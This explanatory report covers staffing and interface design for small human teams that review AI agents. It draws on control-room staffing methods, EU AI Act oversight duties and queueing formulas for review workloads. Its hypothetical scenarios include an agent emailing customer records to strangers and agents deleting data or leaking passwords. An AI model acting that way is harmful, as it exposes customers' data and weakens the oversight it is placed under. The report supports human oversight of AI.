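# Designing Human Oversight Interfaces for Small Teams Reviewing AI Systems

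## What a review team does and why its size varies

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people checking, approving, stopping or correcting what an AI system does. Examples include a radiologist overruling a mistaken scan reading and a programmer refusing to let a coding assistant delete a folder. This work has grown with the spread of AI agents, programs that plan a task and carry it out by running commands, editing files or sending messages. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

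This report calls a person who does this work a reviewer and uses "operator" for people in the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants, where much of the older research comes from. Reviewers work through dashboards, alert lists and approval screens. Designers assume a certain number of people will be using those screens, but the actual number is often different at three in the morning or when problems are at their worst.

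### Approving, watching and checking

In approval, a person decides on an action before the AI system takes it. For example, a coding agent pauses and displays a request to run a command on the developer's computer, and the developer accepts or rejects it. An item that waits for a person's decision is a review request. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approver to a gate, because the process produces nothing without a human decision. A shortage of approvers is therefore easy to see, since the requests pile up.

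In watching, by contrast, the system runs by itself while someone stands ready to step in, such as a worker who monitors an assembly robot with a stop button in reach. Baum and Laux call this position a switch. The watcher often depends on alerts (called alarms in control rooms), which signal that something may be wrong and needs a timely response. If the watcher leaves, the robot keeps running and no queue forms, so the absence may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

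A review team also checks finished work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) imagines the head of a research group whose email agent drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She cannot approve each one without losing the benefit of having an agent, so she might read the log in the evening instead. The usefulness of that check depends on the time limit for intervention, which is how long she has before an action can no longer be prevented or undone. She can still change replies if the agent holds them until she has looked, but if it has already sent them, she can only improve later ones.

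*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that most of the software practitioners it surveyed (52.3%) check the result once the agent has finished, while 30.8% review changes step by step. The same person often does more than one kind of oversight, and does some kinds better than others. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact figure may not apply to other occupations. Still, approving actions this way is risky because a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets, and either may leave no trace in the code the developer later inspects.

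Reviewers also see different things from each position. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that follow. A request for approval that appears after an irreversible step notifies the reviewer but gives them no control over that step.

### When oversight counts as effective

In the summer of 2025, specialists in AI, psychology, design, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to work out what human oversight is. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines it as human activity to monitor and intervene in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, with the aim of sufficiently mitigating risks. A person who is present but reduces no risk is therefore not overseeing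 effectively. How much reduction is "sufficient" is a value judgment, and the seminar's legal working group conceded that the law alone cannot settle it.

The report makes effectiveness depend on four conditions, which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, had worked out a year earlier:

- *Epistemic access*: the reviewer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
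- *Causal power*: the action exists and makes a difference. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, and so does a veto that everyone ignores.
- *Self-control*: the reviewer can choose an action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep undermines this. So does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and Sterz and colleagues give the watching of a fleet of driverless cars as their example.
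- *Fitting intentions*: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. An indifferent reviewer fails here, and a racist one who oversees university admissions could use the override button to do harm.

A reviewer needs all four, though each comes in degrees. Staffing affects some more than others. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to epistemic access and, in extreme cases, to causal power; exhaustion threatens epistemic access and self-control. So if a team of five loses two people, the remaining three may still have every button and permission the team had, but they have less time to understand what they are looking at.

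On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so a lone reviewer with more requests than anyone could read seems not to be fully responsible for what gets through, even if the rota puts them in charge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the framework that grew out of the seminar, warns of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

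### The team on paper and the team at the desk

Design staffing is the team a system was designed for, including the number of reviewers and their skills and duties. On-duty staffing is the number of reviewers present and able to act at a given moment. *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, reflects this difference. Its definition of staffing levels covers both the number of people and whether suitable people are where they are needed, when they are needed. The guide also defines a minimum level, the fewest qualified workers who must be present at all times for safe operation and an adequate emergency response. The equivalent for a review team is minimum staffing, the fewest people with whom an organisation may run the system.

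Suppose an insurer builds an approval screen for four claims reviewers. One day, one of them is ill, another is training a new colleague and a third is at lunch. Design staffing is four, but on-duty staffing is one, and the remaining reviewer is using the same screen.

Some of the causes are predictable. People take breaks and holidays, and ONR expects staffing plans to leave time for training, rest and recovery even in busy periods. Sickness is less predictable, so inspectors check that there is a way to call in a replacement quickly. Nights and long shifts can weaken a team without changing the headcount, so the words "able to act" matter in the definition of on-duty staffing. ONR quotes a finding by the American nuclear regulator that fatigue from shifts of more than 12 hours can raise the probability of human error to more than two or three times its normal level.

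Reviewers' other duties are harder to spot. Many reviewers of coding agents are programmers with their own deadlines, and one participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something. The Dagstuhl working group on driverless cars described a remote supervisor whose oversight tasks keep interrupting other work. ONR asks what happens when several units or facilities share staff. An emergency that affects two of them at once needs the same person for both.

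Some organizations reduce their teams deliberately. Brabazon and Conlin (2001) wrote *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* for Britain's Health and Safety Executive after it had observed chemical sites reducing their operating teams. The concern was mainly about control of abnormal and emergency conditions. HPOG (2016), an oil and gas industry group concerned with human performance, repeats a specialist's story of a petrochemical plant that merged two control rooms and reduced the staff. The manager asked for a stress management course, but adding one person to the room and making minor changes to the layout solved the problem. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a staffing problem can be mistaken for a weakness in the staff.

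A gap can also open when the team stays the same size but its work grows. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that the share of agents' tools that take direct action, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. More actions can mean more review requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) opens with two guard programs for the same coding agent. One sends a human reviewer five actions a day, and the other sends five hundred. The second appears to provide more oversight but gets the worse outcome, because people who face a stream of requests develop approval fatigue and start saying yes out of habit.

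A review team's workload can surge within minutes. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the driverless-taxi company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. The staff answer requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice, but do not watch the cars continuously. Such a ratio depends on few cars needing help at the same moment, and a city-wide event such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 can cause cars across a whole fleet to need help at once.

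A team can also have more reviewers on duty than its interface was designed for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists adding reviewers as one remedy for overload, along with slowing the system down and pausing low-priority agents. But the added reviewers need to know which items are theirs. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their documentation template on a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that the division of responsibility between the two would be unclear. A screen designed for one reviewer, which doesn't show who has taken each item, would probably increase that risk.

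### How far control rooms are a guide

A review desk is much like a control room, which has a handful of operators, a process that mostly runs itself and serious events that are rare and expensive. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided supervising automation into five parts: planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Baum, Kiener and colleagues map all five onto work with AI agents. At Dagstuhl, the working group on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, called its list of problems "old human factors wine in a new bottle".

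Industries that use control rooms have already made many mistakes in staffing and organising work. ONR names Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the BP refinery at Texas City and the Challenger space shuttle among the events to which such mistakes contributed. The same guide cites evidence that computerised interfaces and new plant features do not necessarily reduce the number of staff a site needs, so better software may not shrink a review team.

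The comparison is weaker for the errors themselves. A failing pump often causes an abnormal pressure reading, but a program with a hidden defect can look just like a program without one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw agents at work. They tested the agents' work and looked at the results, but none of these checks was the kind that could reveal a silent defect. Their confidence stayed level across tasks, while their detection of defects varied considerably.

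AI errors are also harder to list in advance. ONR expects a nuclear site to check its minimum team against all the credible events in its safety case, including the one that needs the most people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can write such a list for agents, because their makers build them to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions. Nuclear plants also have failures that nobody predicted, and a review team can certainly list some agent errors, such as deleted data and leaked passwords. Still, a staffing figure based on a list of scenarios deserves less trust at a review desk than in a reactor control room.

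Some review decisions have no clear right answer. Sheridan's framework, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues note, was for physical systems "with clear ground truth", where a measurement can usually settle a disagreement. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose AI agents sign up new clients. When the monitoring software flags a possible violation, a reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one. That takes expertise in the field as well as skill at sorting alerts, and reasonable reviewers may still disagree. Headcount can therefore overstate a team's capacity, since a colleague borrowed from another desk may lack the expertise to judge such cases.

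The last difference is how quickly the volume of work can grow. A company can start more agents far more easily than it can train more reviewers, whereas the number of valves in a refinery does not grow quickly, and a British nuclear site must assess the safety effects of a change to its staffing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents work at superhuman speed and interact with other agents and subagents, which makes real-time oversight difficult even for a fully staffed team.

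The review desk's job is easier in one respect, however, because an agent that drafts contracts or tidies a database can often wait until someone is free, whereas a reactor needs cooling whoever is on shift. Agents that act in the physical world are the exception. A driverless car stopped at a junction, for example, keeps blocking traffic while its request is in the queue.

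## Setting and recording the number of reviewers a design needs

A team can tell that it is short-handed only if somebody has written down how many people the design assumes. Many review screens don't show this number. For example, a queue with a fifteen-minute timer on each request needs a minimum number of reviewers, but the manager who plans the rota can't see that minimum on the screen. High-hazard industries have to state and justify their staffing figures, and they have developed ways to check them on paper before anyone works a shift.

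### Testing a crew against its worst hour

Brabazon and Conlin's method for chemical plants concentrates on hazardous incidents. Assessors take a proposed crew, with its duties already settled, and test whether it could detect an incident, work out the cause and bring the plant back to a safe state in the time available. The method identifies crews that are too small but doesn't calculate a minimum or optimum size, so a company has to propose a number and test it. A crew that fails doesn't always need more people, since the company may be able to redistribute tasks, change procedures or improve the control equipment.

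Much depends on the choice of scenarios. Brabazon and Conlin want the worst case for consequences and the worst case for the operators' workload, which may be different events. For each scenario, the assessors write down who is at the controls, who could help, where everyone is at the start, and what determines the time available, such as the size of a leak or the direction of the wind. If the night and day crews differ, the assessors may need to test both. A team that reviews an AI agent could test one scenario in which the agent starts emailing customer records to strangers, which is severe, but a reviewer can stop it with one decision. The team could also test a broken data feed that puts six hundred doubtful items in the queue before lunch.

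The assessors then check the crew against six principles, almost none of which are specific to chemical plants. Skilled operators should supervise the process continuously. They should have few distractions, such as phone calls, paperwork and nuisance alarms. The extra information they need for a diagnosis should be accessible, correct and easy to understand. They should have reliable communication with colleagues out in the plant. Anyone whose help they need should be able to arrive in time. During recovery, other people should call the emergency services and talk to site security, so that the operators can concentrate on the plant.

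Eight trees of yes/no questions, three on detection and five on diagnosis and recovery, turn the principles into a test. The "ladders" that follow are rating scales that run from poor to best practice on matters such as fatigue, teamwork and willingness to shut the plant down. (There are twelve ladders according to the report's summary, but its main text describes eleven.) The training ladder starts with informal tips from colleagues. One of its higher rungs sets a minimum time per month in the control room for anyone who covers for the regular operator, which would be a sensible rule for a review team that borrows people from other teams.

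A plant can't claim a rung unless it fully meets every rung below. Some managers at an industry seminar also wanted a total score, but Brabazon and Conlin had left one out because good results in one area could hide bad results in another.

Brabazon and Conlin estimate that a group needs about 45 minutes to assess one scenario and an hour for each ladder. At that rate, ten scenarios and all the ladders would take two or three working days, plus the time to gather evidence.

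### The operator who leaves the room

One of the published trees deals with an operator who leaves the control room. The assessors first ask whether someone is always there. If not, they record where the operator goes and the longest time he is away. (A draft used the typical time, but Brabazon and Conlin changed this after trying it out.) They compare the longest absence with the shortest time in which an unrecoverable situation could develop. Even if the absence is short, they also ask what happens if something detains him, because he might fall over or stop to deal with another problem.

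They then ask how an alarm would reach the operator, perhaps through a pager, an external siren or another person. If no alarm would reach the operator, the arrangement fails. If the pager is not reliable enough, the operator needs a reliable back-up. Without one, the arrangement fails unless the team can give a "sufficient and robust justification".

This example, with invented figures, applies the tree to a lone reviewer on a night shift who watches an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. She has only 15 minutes to recall a payment, and her longest break is 30 minutes. Because the break is longer than the time limit for intervention, the outcome depends on how an alert would reach her. Alerts go to her phone, which may be on silent or have no signal in the canteen. The assessors would want a back-up, such as an automatic call to a duty manager who also has permission to stop the agent.

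Even a reliable phone only solves detection. Suppose she takes 3 minutes to notice the message, 4 to walk back and log in, and 7 to work out which payments are wrong. That takes 14 of the 15 minutes, leaving only one for any delay. The cheapest remedy is probably to make the agent hold all payments while she is logged out. Suppliers then wait up to half an hour longer, and the design passes this tree with the same single reviewer, provided she has also dealt with recent payments before she leaves.

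At a desk where the agent needs approval for each payment, a request waits if no one is there to review it. The assessors would then ask what harm the delay could do. It is usually very little for an invoice but could be considerable for a request to block a stolen card.

The tree also shows what other people expect of the person at the desk. At one trial site, an operator worked alone and was often out in the plant. The assessors asked what a contractor would do if he had caused a toxic gas leak, came to report it and found nobody there. Under the site's rules, contractors had to call security, and two contractors said so when questioned. The assessors still proposed a reminder notice in the control room and a question in the weekly audits. A review desk has the same weakness if colleagues usually walk over to report that the agent has done something odd.

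### What a pass is worth

The Health and Safety Executive's *Human factors* guidance calls Brabazon and Conlin's 2001 report essential for assessing staffing levels before and after a change. Under their procedure, the company assesses its present arrangements and then the proposed ones, and revises the plan until the result is at least as good as before. It repeats the assessment within six months of the change.

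They also define a change broadly, to include new alarm software, a transfer of operators from another part of the site, and the loss of office staff who used to answer the phones. By the same logic, a review team should reassess when its agent gets a new model or permission to use a new tool, even if the rota stays the same.

The evidence for the method is modest. Brabazon and Conlin tried it at two companies, for four days each, on a sample of scenarios. They concluded that it was hard to manipulate, but one person at the seminar called it "very subjective and dependent on the auditor". The trials don't show that plants that pass have fewer accidents.

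Conlin and O'Meara (2004), in *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements*, applied the method to an Australian plant where a gas release and fire in 1998 killed two workers and cut off most of the state of Victoria's natural gas for two weeks. They concluded from testimony to the official inquiry that the plant had not fully met any of the six principles. The panel operator worked twelve-hour shifts with no formal cover for his breaks, and colleagues sometimes acknowledged his alarms without telling him. This makes the principles look relevant, but Conlin had helped to write the method, both analysts knew about the accident beforehand, and a plant that never had a fire might have met the principles just as poorly.

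*Safe staffing levels* (Wright and King, 2020) describes newer guidance from the Energy Institute, a British professional body, and lists what the 2001 method leaves out. The method covers the staff who identify and respond to alarms in a control room, but not maintenance workers, firefighters or a long emergency. It also doesn't aim to cover ordinary operations, and it may miss shift patterns, staff turnover and time spent on other duties. Some of these limits depend on how people use the method, since Brabazon and Conlin found that they often had to assess the whole shift team. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) had already added a ladder for automated plant. The gap on ordinary operations matters for AI review because a team may cope with an emergency and still approve requests carelessly during routine work.

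The newer approach starts with an inventory of activities and estimates the staff needed for each. It then adds an allowance for auxiliary duties, supervision and shifts, and produces a list of required posts that someone can check independently. For example, Wright and King add a fifth person to a team of four who each spend 25% of their time on auxiliary duties. That is slightly too few if the fifth person also has auxiliary duties, because four people's full-time work would then require 5.3 people (4 ÷ 0.75).

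### Texas City and the missing board operator

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that makes components for petrol. They overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board published its report on the accident in 2007.

The Board found that a single board operator, the person at the control screens, was responsible for three process units that day. Start-up is especially hazardous and creates far more work than steady running. An earlier staffing assessment had recommended an additional board operator for every start-up of this unit, but the refinery did not assign one. As Wright and King report, several key operators had also worked between 29 and 37 consecutive twelve-hour shifts, and the Board concluded that fatigue contributed to the overfilling.

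Staffing was one cause among many. A faulty instrument showed the liquid level falling while the tower was filling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The control display did not clearly show the imbalance between flow in and flow out. Managers had allowed the start-up despite earlier reports of faulty equipment, and many of the dead were in or near temporary trailers placed too close to the unit. A second board operator would have seen the same false reading. He might still have had time to ask where the liquid was going, which is harder for someone running two other units, but nobody can say how likely that was.

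A single staffing number was not enough for the refinery's board, because start-up needed a higher one. The refinery already had this advice, but nothing stopped the start-up when the extra person was missing. For a review team, the equivalent period would be the first days after a new agent goes live. A plan could require an additional reviewer for that period and keep the agent switched off until that reviewer has logged in.

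### A fixed table or a case for each design

Regulators can set the number themselves or ask each organization to justify its own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done both. According to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), the rules before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 required one licensed operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In 1983 the NRC added a table of minimum numbers to the federal regulations, at 10 CFR 50.54(m). For example, a single operating reactor needs two senior operators and two other operators on site.

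An inspector can check a crew against such a table in seconds, and a manager under pressure to cut costs can't argue with it. But the NRC based the numbers on large water-cooled reactors, and it acknowledges in its guidance that they could be too high or too low for other designs. The table fits the small reactors in NuScale (2021) badly. NuScale wanted to run up to twelve of them from one control room, but the table covers at most two per room, and a related clause would have required an operator at the controls for every fuelled reactor. The company first proposed six operators in total and later three, which the NRC accepted after simulator trials.

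A table also covers only the staff it lists. NRC's *Issue 175* records that some plants had assigned additional fire brigade and security duties to operations staff. Because the table covers only licensed operators, a plant could meet its requirements and still have too few people to do everything an emergency required.

*Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (NUREG-1791; Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) sets out a case-by-case review for plants that want a different number. NRC staff examine the plant's intended way of operating, its most demanding conditions, experience at similar plants, the division of work between people and machines, the tasks, the job definitions and finally a test of the proposed crew.

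In 2026 the NRC made this approach the normal one for plants licensed under Part 53, a new set of rules. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 is optional and the older licensing routes remain. An applicant whose plant needs individually licensed operators proposes its own minimum crew and supports the proposal with analysis. Once the NRC approves the plan, the rule in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* requires the company to maintain that crew.

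The 2026 guidance for NRC staff is a good source of questions for a review team. It calls for the plan to list who may substitute for whom, what other duties people have on shift and how long they take to travel in or log in from home. It warns against giving one person conflicting jobs, such as a senior operator who is supposed to maintain an overview but also has to work the controls. The crew must also be able to reach someone with engineering expertise when a situation goes beyond procedures and training, and the NRC has accepted a response time of up to 10 minutes. One engineer may serve several plants if the designs are similar and an analysis shows that the workload is manageable.

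AI review desks differ at least as much as reactors do, so a universal table of reviewers per agent would probably be wrong for most of them. The case-by-case approach, however, needs a competent sceptic to review each justification. The NRC employs such people, but most companies that run AI agents have nobody in that role, and a team that approves its own justification can justify almost any number of reviewers. A company could reduce this risk by having someone outside the team review the justification and by setting a simple minimum number of reviewers that no analysis can override.

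### Two hours below the minimum

Anyone who sets a minimum also has to decide what happens when somebody suddenly falls ill. The technical specifications that come with American reactor licences cover this case. NRC's *Minimum Shift Crew Composition*, a crew table for one reactor, allows the crew to be one person short for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, provided that the plant acts immediately to restore the minimum. NuScale's approved staffing plan has a similar two-hour allowance. It also requires a senior operator in the control room and a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor contains fuel.

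The allowance covers a sudden illness but not a holiday, a meeting or a vacancy the company has been slow to fill. It also requires someone to start looking for a replacement at once. The search can take up to two hours, but the company can't plan to run each shift short for that long.

A review team could adopt the same rule, but it shouldn't copy the number. Many AI agents, unlike a reactor, can safely stop until someone is back on duty, which is a reason to shorten the allowance or limit it to low-risk work. The right length also depends on how quickly a replacement can arrive and become useful. If the nearest qualified person is three hours away, a two-hour allowance means two hours of reduced staffing followed by a shutdown, and the team should write that in the plan.

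### What European law asks of each company

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides the duty of oversight between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses it. The duties described here apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. They generally don't cover coding assistants in ordinary use.

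Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, overrule it and stop it. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

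Neither article sets a general number of reviewers. The one exception is for remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses. The Act's preamble adds that the two people may come from different organisations and that one of them may operate the system.

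If a deployer bound by this rule has only one reviewer on duty, nobody can act on a match until a second person is available. The rule sets how many people must confirm each match but doesn't limit how many matches each person can confirm. Two reviewers who confirm a thousand matches a day would still comply, though they are unlikely to examine each face with much care.

Under the Act's original text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit. They apply from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Anyone planning around a deadline can check the current dates in the version of the Act now in force.

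### When one company designs and another staffs

The division of duties can leave a mismatch between a tool's design and a site's staffing unnoticed. Suppose a software company sells hospitals a tool that flags urgent scans, with an alert screen designed for two radiologists. One hospital has a single radiologist at night, who also covers the emergency department. The company doesn't know this, and the hospital doesn't know that the screen assumes two people, so both can believe they have done their part.

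The law only partly fills this gap. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures and state the computing and hardware resources the system needs, but it doesn't explicitly require them to state the number of people. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff when it carries out the provider's measures. One could argue that a system that needs two reviewers can't be overseen "effectively" if the instructions omit that fact. A conscientious provider will mention staffing anyway, but a buyer can't count on finding the number in the instructions.

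NuScale offers a better model because it designs reactors that other companies will run. Its staffing plan states the conditions under which a three-person crew is valid. The plant's accident analysis must not rely on any operator action in the accidents the plant was designed to withstand. The few important actions in more extreme events must be easy to recognise and simple enough for one operator to carry out from the control room. A plant that doesn't meet these conditions needs a new evaluation. When NuScale planned a more powerful version of the reactor, the NRC examined whether the conditions would still protect against a hidden increase in workload.

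A provider of AI tools could write the same kind of statement, such as "Two reviewers are enough for up to 300 alerts a shift if they have no other duties and can delay any action by at least 20 minutes." The hospital in the example would immediately see that its night shift doesn't meet these conditions. It could ask the provider for a different configuration, add a person or leave the tool off at night.

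### Writing the assumption down

A usable record has to be short enough for a shift manager to read and specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. "Adequate staffing at all times" is too vague. The example below continues the case of the agent that pays invoices. Its figures are invented, but each entry covers a question that has caused trouble in a control room.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
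| System and permissions | Invoice agent, version 3; may pay approved suppliers up to €5,000 |
| Design staffing | Three reviewers from 08:00 to 20:00; one at night |
| Minimum staffing | Two by day, one at night |
| Skills and authority | Trained on payment fraud; at least 10 hours at the desk in the past month; may stop the agent without asking |
| Other duties | Supplier phone calls by day; none at night |
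| Volume assumed | Up to 40 alerts per day shift and 10 per night shift |
| Time limit for intervention | 15 minutes after payment |
| Scenarios tested | Changed bank details; duplicated invoice file; reviewer taken ill at night |
| Breaks | Another reviewer covers by day; at night the agent holds payments |
| Expert help | Fraud specialist on call, answers within 10 minutes |
| Higher-risk periods | One extra reviewer for the first week after a new version |
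| Unexpected absence | One reviewer may continue by day for up to one hour, with payments above €1,000 on hold; with nobody on duty, the agent stops |
| Owner and reassessment | Head of payments; before any change to the agent, its volume or the rota, and again within six months |

The record should also distinguish seats from employees. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. For large reactors, an NRC criterion calls for enough licensed staff to fill five shift rotations. If a company hires only one person to fill a nightly reviewer seat, the seat will be empty many nights of the year.

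Someone then has to compare the record with the actual staffing. Wright and King describe a site with 200 safety-critical posts that tracks the share it has filled, which in their example falls from 93% to 85% by July and recovers to 92% in December. They also suggest counting "singletons", the critical roles that only one employee can perform. On a small review team, most roles may be singletons, and a percentage is of little use to the manager. A list of names beside each role, with the gaps left visible, would be more useful.

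## Calculating the load on each reviewer

The assumed maximum in the staffing record for the invoice agent is 40 alerts per day shift. Whether the reviewers can handle 40 depends on how long each alert takes and how evenly they arrive. A manager can work out much of this on paper.

The method comes from telephone exchanges. In 1917 the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published formulas for how long callers would wait when all the lines were busy, and call centres still use them to plan staff. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for keeping AI agents within set rules, applies one of these formulas, Erlang C, to the requests that agents pass to people.

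### From arrivals to waiting time

The arrival rate is the number of review requests per hour. For a system that refers only its doubtful cases to people, *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) calculates it as the number of decisions per hour multiplied by the share referred. A system that makes 480 decisions an hour and refers 5% of them produces 24 requests an hour.

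Review time is the average time one reviewer spends on one request, including opening it and recording the decision. Waiting time is the time between a request's arrival and the start of its review. Utilisation is the share of a reviewer's time taken up by work that has arrived.

If each of the 24 requests takes 5 minutes, two hours of work arrive every hour. Utilisation is then 50% with four reviewers, 67% with three and 100% with two. A manager should calculate utilisation from arrivals rather than from how busy people look, because two reviewers look equally busy whether they receive two or three hours of work per hour.

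Erlang C gives the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy. Let *n* be the number of reviewers and *a* the hours of work that arrive per hour. Then:

Probability of waiting = B ÷ (A + B)

A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!

B = aⁿ/n! × n/(n − a)

The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. With three reviewers and *a* = 2, A is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and B is 8/6 × 3 = 4, so a request has a 4/9 probability of having to wait. The average wait across all requests is this probability multiplied by the review time and divided by (n − a), which here is 4/9 × 5 ÷ 1, or 2.2 minutes.

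| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Average wait | Requests that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 26 seconds | 0.3% |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 2.2 minutes | 6% |
| 2 | 100% | nearly all, eventually | grows without limit | nearly all, eventually |

Going from four reviewers to three makes the average wait five times as long, but a two-minute wait may still be harmless. Going from three to two is much worse. Two reviewers can complete 24 requests an hour, the same number that arrive, but the requests arrive irregularly. In a quiet ten minutes the reviewers run out of work, and they can't use that idle time later when five requests arrive together, so the backlog tends to grow.

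Short absences have a similar effect. If two of the three reviewers go to a one-hour meeting, the third completes 12 requests while 24 arrive, leaving a backlog of 12. When the others return, the full team can complete 36 an hour, 12 more than arrive, so it needs another hour to clear the backlog.

The last column matters most when intervention has a time limit. If a payment becomes final 15 minutes after an alert and the review takes 5, a reviewer has to start within 10. With three reviewers, about three alerts every two hours would miss that deadline, even though the average wait is only 2.2 minutes. *SARC* requires designers to state how long each kind of escalated action stays reversible and to keep the wait within a bound set by that period. If the wait exceeds the bound, the system refuses the action by default.

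When more work arrives than reviewers can handle, a faster screen may help a little, but the team mainly needs more reviewers or fewer requests. Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, simulated robot boats that shared one operator. The boats learned when to join the queue and when to carry on alone, which carried some risk of a failure that would take the operator longer to fix. They spent up to 68% less time idle than when every boat had to join the queue. An AI system can similarly raise its escalation threshold when too few reviewers are available.

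### Why a small team needs more spare time

If a company plans every desk for 75% utilisation, its reviewers will be equally busy, but requests will wait longer at some desks than at others. With 5-minute reviews, 75% utilisation means 36 requests an hour for a team of four, 18 for a team of two and 9 for a lone reviewer.

| Reviewers | Average wait at 75% utilisation | Load that keeps the average wait at 2.5 minutes |
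|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 minutes | 36 requests an hour (75% utilisation) |
| 2 | 6.4 minutes | 14 requests an hour (58%) |
| 1 | 15 minutes | 4 requests an hour (33%) |

This is because all four reviewers are less likely to be busy when a request arrives than a lone reviewer is. Even when all four are busy, one of them becomes free every 75 seconds on average, whereas a lone reviewer takes 5 minutes to finish.

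The lone reviewer has to be free two-thirds of the time to answer as quickly as the team of four. This spare time keeps the wait short, but a manager may be tempted to fill it with other duties because it may look like waste on a productivity report.

The same figures support using a shared queue. Four reviewers with separate lists can take 4 requests an hour each, or 16 in total, before the average wait exceeds 2.5 minutes. If they share one list, they can take 36. This works only if any of them can handle any request. If just one of the four can judge suspected fraud, only one reviewer is available for fraud cases, however many are on duty.

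### How many agents one person can supervise

Erlang's formula starts from the number of requests, but a manager may know only how many agents the company wants to run. Robotics researchers had a similar problem, and Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* proposed fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once.

It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. (Olsen and Goodrich preferred "interaction effort", because nobody can see from outside whether a user is thinking about the robot or daydreaming.)

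Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a coding agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a reviewer's time, the fan-out is 25 ÷ 5, or five agents. Reviewing all five takes the whole 25-minute cycle, so the reviewer's utilisation is 100%. The schedule works only if the agents need help strictly in turn.

If each agent stops to wait for approval, an overloaded reviewer of five agents never has more than five requests in the queue, because a waiting agent sends no more. Agents sit idle, but the backlog doesn't grow endlessly as it does for the two reviewers in the earlier example. This limit doesn't apply to agents that keep working while they wait.

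Olsen and Goodrich expected real teams to handle fewer robots than the formula predicts. People can remember the state of only so many robots, and each interaction takes more effort as robots are added. Neglect time also depends on the user, since someone who distrusts a robot checks on it sooner. Neglect time can be a misleading target, because slowing a robot down lengthens it without getting more work done.

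Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting for its operator:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

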